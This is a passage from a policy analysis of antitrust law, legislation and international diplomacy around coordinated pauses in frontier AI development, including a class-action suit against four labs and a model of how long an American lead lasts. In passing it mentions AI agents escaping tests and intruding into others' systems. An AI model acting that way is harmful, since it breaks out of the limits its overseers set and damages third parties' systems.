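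Labs could more safely argue that some cooperation improves competition. If every lab used the same test of how easily a model can be misused, customers could compare models much as they compare cars by crash ratings. This is a good defence of shared tests, but it's hard to extend to an agreement that delays models.

### From pausing alone to a formal agreement

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the four versions of coordinated pausing, in which a dangerous test result at one lab stops related work at the others.

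| Design | What the labs promise | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each promises the auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | Substantial, but easier to defend |
| Formal agreement | Labs promise each other to pause | High; a court may condemn it per se |
| Legal requirement | Nothing; each obeys the law | None |

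A lab that decides for itself to pause runs little legal risk, even if the labs watch each other closely. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by companies is not, by itself, enough evidence of a conspiracy. If OpenAI saw Anthropic's 14-day wait and independently adopted one, it would probably be within the law. If executives of the two companies had first discussed the wait, and each had made its own conditional on the other's, a plaintiff would have a much better case. Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which labs copy each other's good practices, therefore carries less legal risk than his proposal for joint limits.

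The shared-auditor arrangement is harder to judge. Each lab has a contract only with the auditor, and if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion, the labs have a respectable argument that the rule of reason applies. But a failed test at Anthropic would stop work at OpenAI, as it would under an output restriction.

Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause effective also help to prove an illegal agreement. Labs need firm commitments, warnings to each other, inspections and penalties for cheating. A plaintiff could use the commitments to prove the terms, the warnings to prove contact between rivals, and the inspection reports to prove that each lab was relying on the others. Even an evaluator's yes-or-no answers to rival labs would create this kind of evidence. The labs could keep the arrangement vague to reduce the legal risk, but then they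 couldn't tell whether anyone was cheating. They also couldn't count on a court to hold a cheat to the contract, because courts generally won't enforce illegal agreements.

OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead raises a similar problem. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and Felstead thinks the resulting deal might count as an agreement to restrict output.

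Labs could also break the law while doing something that sounds responsible. For example, they might agree on a minimum price for their safest models so they could all afford safety research, or avoid duplicating work by agreeing that one would serve businesses and another consumers. Courts would probably treat the first as price fixing and the second as dividing a market. Telling a rival a planned release date is also risky, since the rival may then feel free to delay its own release.

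Most joint safety work carries less legal risk. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead expects that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models for safety research would usually survive a legal challenge. But a company's lawyers may advise against such work if it could lead to years of litigation. Felstead suggests that fear of litigation may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. This is a guess, and the labs also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models to themselves.

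### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes Grok. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that they filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California, accuse the companies of colluding to slow AI development, and want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription since 12 September.

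The plaintiffs claim that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes a subscription worth less. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They also don't allege that the companies invented their safety concerns.

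According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs relied on press reports and executives' public statements, and had neither the leaked emails nor the informant that conspiracy cases often depend on. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace the coordination back to July, when lab leaders and employees signed the joint statement on pacing, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

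The plaintiffs also use the labs' legal caution as evidence against them, arguing that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

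Lehane's statement is probably their best evidence, because it confirms private contact between rivals. It doesn't show that the companies discussed pace, and they could have been discussing tests or security, which would be much easier to defend. The public statements are weaker evidence of a deal. Altman promised to let in outside evaluators, Musk promised nothing, and no company named a date, a compute limit or a level of capability at which it would stop.

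The plaintiffs will also struggle to show that they lost anything. Anthropic and Google kept releasing new models through the autumn, and OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results.

The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to private arbitration instead of court. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate itself, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision was procedural and doesn't settle whether the labs had an illegal agreement.

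As an invented example, suppose the companies did pause together for a year, 30 million people were paying $20 a month, and a jury decided that slower progress had made their subscriptions worth 10% less. The damages would be $720 million, trebled to $2.16 billion. Four companies of this size could pay that. The injunction the plaintiffs want would do more to prevent a slowdown, because it would forbid joint limits on the speed of development, on computing and training, and on release dates. That would rule out most of the coordination Amodei proposed among labs in democracies.

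### The dispute over an exemption

The labs have asked for different amounts of protection. In 2024 Anthropic wanted regulators to explain what safety cooperation existing law allowed. The waiver Amodei sought would have covered only certain conversations. By contrast, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

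Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, told an audience in Washington on 15 September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Strict testing rules can do this because large companies can more easily afford to comply, and an exemption would let those companies discuss the limits among themselves.

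Other critics also suspect a commercial motive. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many people in the labs sincerely hold their views on safety. But he told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American models.

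A pause by a few American labs would be a poor way to make money, though, because competitors outside the agreement could catch up and take their customers. It would work as a cartel only if somebody also held back those competitors. Regulation could do that, so Ferguson's combination of regulation and exemption is more worrying than an exemption alone. Officials therefore have a reason to check whether any proposed limit would apply to small companies that pose little danger.

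Industries have misused cooperation before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. They had presented the programme as a public service, as labs might present a joint pause.

Officials who oppose an exemption mostly argue that safety work doesn't need one. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws deal with dangerous products and make no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make a safe product. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Evan Miller, a lawyer at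 Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

These assurances are convincing for warnings, tests and security fixes, but they don't settle whether labs may agree on how fast to develop AI. Kanter's claim that companies can make safe products without coordinating leaves out the collective action problem. If that problem is as serious as the labs claim, permission to share test results won't solve it.

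For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts and published their answers without names. Most of those quoted rejected an exemption, though several wanted guidance. One thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. The panel is useful for its range of arguments, but the Chamber chose its members and didn't report how many held each view.

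### What each legal route would protect

The labs don't have to choose between a broad exemption and no protection. The table compares the main options.

| Route | What it could cover | Who could still challenge the labs | Would it permit a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | One plan, described in advance | States, customers, and the department if it changes its mind | Only if the department accepts the plan |
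| New collaboration guidelines | Broad kinds of joint work | States and customers | Possibly, but only as far as federal enforcement goes |
| Statement like the one of 2014 | Technical warnings | States and customers | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Anyone, but under the rule of reason | Probably not |
| Exemption by statute | Whatever Congress lists | Nobody, for conduct Congress has exempted | Only if Congress includes it |
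| Statute that requires pauses | Compliance with the law | Nobody, for what the law requires | Yes |

To get a business review letter, labs would describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. The department can say that it doesn't currently intend to, say that it will, or decline to answer. If it declines, the labs could be worse off, because they would have drawn attention to the plan without getting any assurance. Even a favourable answer doesn't prevent the department from acting later, and it doesn't bind subscribers like those in the *Buist* case. Still, a review letter would suit an arrangement with clear terms, such as a shared auditor, and Woodward's offer of a meeting makes it easier to ask. One member of the Chamber's panel wanted replies to be prompt, which matters to companies that release new models every few months.

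Guidelines would help more companies at once. The FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against withdrawing them. The agencies are now revising them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead reports that several respondents to the agencies' public inquiry asked for protection for AI safety work. The old guidelines had "safety zones" for collaborators with no more than 20% of a market between them, or with at least three independent research efforts competing against them. Neither would help the biggest labs much. The agencies could state in new guidelines that they will judge a temporary pause triggered by a test under the rule of reason. Judges might find that persuasive, but they wouldn't have to follow it.

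The agencies already have a precedent for dealing with warnings between companies. In April 2014 they announced that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signature of a malicious program, without breaking antitrust law. They distinguished this from sharing prices, output or business plans. The next year Congress exempted such exchanges by statute. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information or assistance that labs exchange to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from frontier models. The draft exemption would have protected a lab that warned its rivals about agents escaping from tests, but it doesn't clearly cover an agreement to stop training.

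The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge many joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, not three times that amount. Labs could probably use the act to design tests together under a contract. But its definition of a joint venture leaves out agreements that restrict how a member markets, distributes or provides its products, and Felstead reads this as excluding pauses. He suggests that Congress amend the act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review. The act also protects organisations that set standards, but not the companies that take part in them, so labs couldn't avoid the exclusion by calling a joint limit a standard.

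Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. A president who considered runaway AI a threat to national security might try to use it to pace AI development, though this would be a new use.

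Informal encouragement from the White House is much less useful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to hold up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that the officials' approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress hadn't authorised the scheme. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to meet to set safety standards, and they would take a legal risk if those talks turned into an agreement on pace.

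A law requiring pauses would remove the antitrust problem most cleanly, because labs that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. If Congress adopted Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, the government would impose it on each lab, so the labs wouldn't need a contract with each other. Inspectors could then collect detailed evidence of compliance without giving subscribers grounds to sue.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

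American permission wouldn't protect the labs in Europe, where they also have customers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

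The Commission doesn't need to find a formal agreement either. It can act on "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, or on exchanges of sensitive information. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes EU officials taking this approach to pricing software. UK law bans similar conduct, and in February 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a common data company. Neither example concerns AI safety, but labs that used a shared auditor would have to make sure it didn't pass release dates or business plans between them.

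EU law may be more open than US law to arguments about public benefit. It allows an agreement that restricts competition if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among manufacturers to stop making their least energy-efficient washing machines, counting the reduction in pollution as a benefit. The manufacturers knew roughly how much electricity the better machines would save. A pause could prevent much greater harm, but nobody can yet measure how much danger a three-month delay to an AI model would avoid.

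## Bringing in governments, China and the labs that refuse

A law that made every lab slow down would bind even labs that disliked the limit, and it would remove the need for a private agreement, with its antitrust risks. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei writing in September that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

Relying on governments also has problems. Congress can take years to pass a law, while labs release new models every few months, so a threshold set in law may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Officials usually know less about a model than its developer does, and they may block a harmless one or approve a dangerous one. Governments may not want a slowdown at all, because they want powerful AI for their armed forces and economies. And a country can enforce its laws only on companies that operate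 or sell there.

The European Union already has a law of this kind, the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Any developer that offers such a model in the EU, including an American or Chinese company, must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But the act doesn't limit how soon the developer may train a better model.

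### The White House and Congress

At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" and that people had to watch it. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a company releases a model but includes some national security measures.

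On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Nothing in that description would allow it to stop a training run. The deadlines that officials and the signatories of the White House Accord agreed in December don't limit the pace of development either.

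The word "superintelligence" causes some confusion because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order imposes no duties on companies. However, the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term, which could change what existing AI laws cover if Congress adopted it. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so a ban on superintelligence in their sense would be very different from a ban on what the White House now calls by that name.

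The administration has still held back particular models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's in June. Without a published rule, a lab can't predict which model the White House will object to next, and a rival can't tell whether it will be treated the same way. The government also has little capacity to test models itself. Its testing centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

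Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go much further than Amodei does. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses people in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one. People who recklessly broke some provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

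The House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its training used at least 10^25 operations. That is about half of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 needed, and the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example could perform that many in three days. The pause would therefore cover most of the models people already use, as well as the ones that frighten researchers. Once the department was set up, its head could change the threshold each year.

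A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill to ban superintelligence, the engineer in a personal capacity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But the bill is still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends. Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats did well in November's midterm elections, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

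The industry offered a weaker draft in October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote in an X post, reproduced by Common Dreams, that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He said people at Anthropic now call it a mistake, which he doesn't find plausible. Amodei has promised to make lobbying for his own, stricter principles one of his top priorities, and Anthropic could prove Bullock wrong by backing a bill that reflects them in the new Congress.

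### The British proposal

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global agreement to keep people in control of AI. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies next year, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
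- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail is much harder to meet than it sounds. A day earlier, the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). If governments enforced the guardrail strictly, they might have to stop frontier development altogether, but if they treated it as an aspiration, the compact would add little to promises that labs have already made. None of the four guardrails limits capability or speed.

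Both the United States and China belong to the G20, which helps Burnham. But G20 leaders won't meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, which he admits is too late, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute will publish proposed standards before this year's meeting in Miami. Britain can offer other countries good testers, but it has little direct power over the American labs, including DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet.

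### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September, their governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They didn't agree on a name for the talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calls the "AI Dialogue", according to the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

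Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good testing practices and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. An unwritten understanding that one side has described is a weak basis for planning, and this one does not cover the pace of research.

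An incident channel could still be useful. If AI agents from an American lab broke into Chinese systems, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of the US government. But somebody would first have to know whose agents they were. Hugging Face detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. A government would probably want an answer within hours.

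*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular talks between the two governments and notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Talks can lead to limits, but that may take a long time. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and did not sign their first agreement limiting strategic missiles until 1972.

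### The labs that haven't joined

Meta is the clearest hold-out among the American labs. Zuckerberg said in September that labs could police themselves without a cartel or anyone's permission, according to Freedom Bunker. Other people at the company sound more worried. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter in July. On 22 November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Wang wants researchers to leave their "default path", but that doesn't commit Meta to slowing down, and Zuckerberg controls the company.

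Google's position is less clear. Hassabis has supported pacing, but he stopped running DeepMind day to day in August. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", and since mid-October it has released Gemini 4 models in quick succession. Google signed the White House Accord but not the Paris declaration. Rivals would learn more from a public commitment by Pichai or Kavukcuoglu than from another sympathetic comment by Hassabis.

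Musk supported the 2023 call for a pause shortly before he announced xAI, and he made no commitment on xAI's behalf when he endorsed Amodei's September essay. A law would matter most for a company like his, whose leader says he agrees but hasn't offered a limit that anyone could check.

The leading Chinese developers have made few of these promises. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but only American companies signed the White House Accord. Chinese labs have published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month this year, and once people have downloaded a model, no government can recall it. Chinese analysts also have doubts about Anthropic's motives. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai treated the company's earlier call for a global pause as policy advocacy, and judged that it had been less well received than Anthropic hoped. Anthropic has also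 lobbied to restrict China's access to chips, which makes it a poor messenger for a joint slowdown.

### How far the followers trail

Estimates of the gap differ because they compare different models in different ways. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had put the best open-weight models about three months behind. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the difference between Epoch's two figures suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the method. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to eight months behind.

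Those figures are about a year old. More recently, in September, Mozilla put the gap at a little over four months for open-weight models. Amodei said in November that American labs were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to his proposal, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index when it appeared on 4 November. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra two months earlier, so the gap on that index was about two months.

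Benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. A developer can raise its model's scores by training it on tasks like those in the tests, or on answers from a competitor's model, without matching that competitor on unfamiliar work. The estimates also compare only released models, and American labs have stronger ones that they haven't released. But a follower that is months behind on average may still match the leaders on a particular ability that worries people, such as hacking.

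### A six-month pause against a four-month gap

Suppose every American lab stops improving its models for six months, and the best lab outside the agreement is behind by as much progress as the leading American lab normally makes in four months.

The result depends on how fast the followers move once the leader stops. If the gap has been steady, they have been moving as fast as the leader. At that speed they draw level after four months and are two months ahead when the pause ends. They might slow down because they would have no new American models to copy, or speed up if customers and researchers moved to them.

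If r is the followers' speed as a fraction of the leader's normal speed, and s is the speed the leader keeps during the pause, the leader's remaining lead after T months is

4 − (r − s) × T

The last column of the table assumes a leaky pause, in which the leader still makes a quarter of its usual progress, for example through small experiments.

| Followers' speed (r) | Time to draw level if the leader stops completely | Leader's position after six months, complete stop | Leader's position after six months, leaky pause |
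|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 1 month ahead | 2.5 months ahead |
| 0.75 | 5.3 months | Half a month behind | 1 month ahead |
| 1 | 4 months | 2 months behind | Half a month behind |
| 1.25 | 3.2 months | 3.5 months behind | 2 months behind |

If followers keep working at full speed, a complete six-month stop delays the next advance by only four months, because one of them then makes it. If that lab publishes its weights, everyone gets the new ability, including people who remove the safeguards. The American labs might still use the time well, but the last two months would benefit them less and have greater drawbacks.

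The starting gap matters as much as speed. If the American labs' unreleased models are two months ahead of their released ones, the true gap is six months, and a follower at full speed catches up just as the pause ends. If one American lab refuses to join, the relevant gap is the one between American labs, which is often smaller. This is a good reason to prefer a law to a voluntary pact. A law can't slow Chinese labs, but it would let American labs plan around their lead over China instead of the much smaller gaps between them.

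Amodei once assumed there would be more time. He told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its models safe. His latest estimate puts the lead at six to twelve months, so the same six months would take up between half and all of it.

### Whether slowing down hands the lead to China

In the same interview, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead "absolutely correct". He proposed restricting China's supply of advanced chips so that American labs would have a bigger lead and could give some of it up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same case and calls chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. In the worked example, chip controls help by widening the gap and reducing r. At r = 0.5, the Americans would lose most but not all of their lead in a six-month pause.

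Washington hasn't applied the controls consistently, and it licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 chips. The controls may also make an agreement less likely. Amodei wants to keep them in place while negotiating with China on safety, and Chinese officials may see this as a deal that would keep their country in second place. Washington could offer to loosen the controls, but only in return for limits that inspectors could check, because chips are hard to take back.

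Better security is less controversial. If a Chinese lab stole an American model's weights, it would close the gap overnight, whatever the labs had agreed. Anthropic is using part of its six-week delay to make such theft harder. A pause used this way could leave the American labs with a shorter but more secure lead.

### Who would gain from regulation

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his remarks. In August he attacked a proposed federal testing body as a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where American drivers wait for their licences. He expects models to face similar waits, perhaps of years, while China wins.

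*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the labs to go ahead and slow themselves down, without an antitrust waiver or an approval process, because product liability already disciplines them. Europe is strengthening that liability, and from 9 December it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. But liability works best when a product injures an identifiable customer. It is much less useful against a danger that arises before release, or one so large that the company couldn't pay for the damage. And without a waiver, labs that slowed down by agreeing with each other not to build superintelligence could face antitrust suits.

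Congress could address his fear of delay more directly by giving the regulator a deadline, after which a lab could proceed unless the regulator objected. That would keep labs from waiting indefinitely, but a model would go ahead whenever the tests were inconclusive, which may happen most often with the most capable models.

The American Conservative compares Amodei's proposals to cartels in the 1930s and suspects that open-weight competitors are the real target. It also argues that pacing would let the labs cut their spending without fear of anyone overtaking them. The second argument is weaker, because contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for much of its computing whether or not it uses the chips. Whether the rule would hurt competitors depends on how Congress writes it. A limit on the most capable models would stop the leaders first and let smaller rivals catch up. A licence that every developer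 needed would favour the leaders, because a company with hundreds of lawyers can get one more easily than a start-up can.

A threshold of 10^25 operations may be too low to spare small firms, as compute thresholds are meant to do. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size takes about seven million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier example, or $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The Sanders and Casar bill could also affect companies that never train a model from scratch. A small business that adapts a large open-weight model to its own records would presumably have to stop during the pause, because the bill forbids fine-tuning covered systems. Congress could avoid much of this by raising the threshold and exempting minor modifications.

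Capture could also produce rules that are too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that if regulators can't judge a model's dangers, companies may carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Anthropic's support for the October draft makes this worry more plausible than the one about a crushing new bureaucracy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. That is a reason for Congress to draft the rules itself rather than take a draft from any lab, but it doesn't settle whether Amodei's proposed rules are good.

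### Whether pacing is enough

Sanders says that someone racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, argues more specifically that Amodei's waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Lifland's estimates give him some support, since they suggest that even a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months.

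Amodei replies that a pause is infeasible, that AI will bring great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Most of the benefits would still come after a delay. His best argument is the last, and its strength depends on how far China is behind the American labs. On most of the estimates above, a pause of two or three months by all the American labs looks possible, but a year-long pause doesn't unless China joins or falls much further behind.

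A permanent American ban would run into the same limit within months. Sanders and Casar seem to recognise this, because their bill also calls for international agreements to prevent the development of superintelligence elsewhere, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Until such agreements existed, the ban would stop only the labs that American inspectors can enter. Supporters could answer that the race would slow because the followers would lose the American models they learn from, and that a slower race led by someone else is still safer than a fast one. That would be true if the followers slowed down a great deal, but nobody has tested how much they would.
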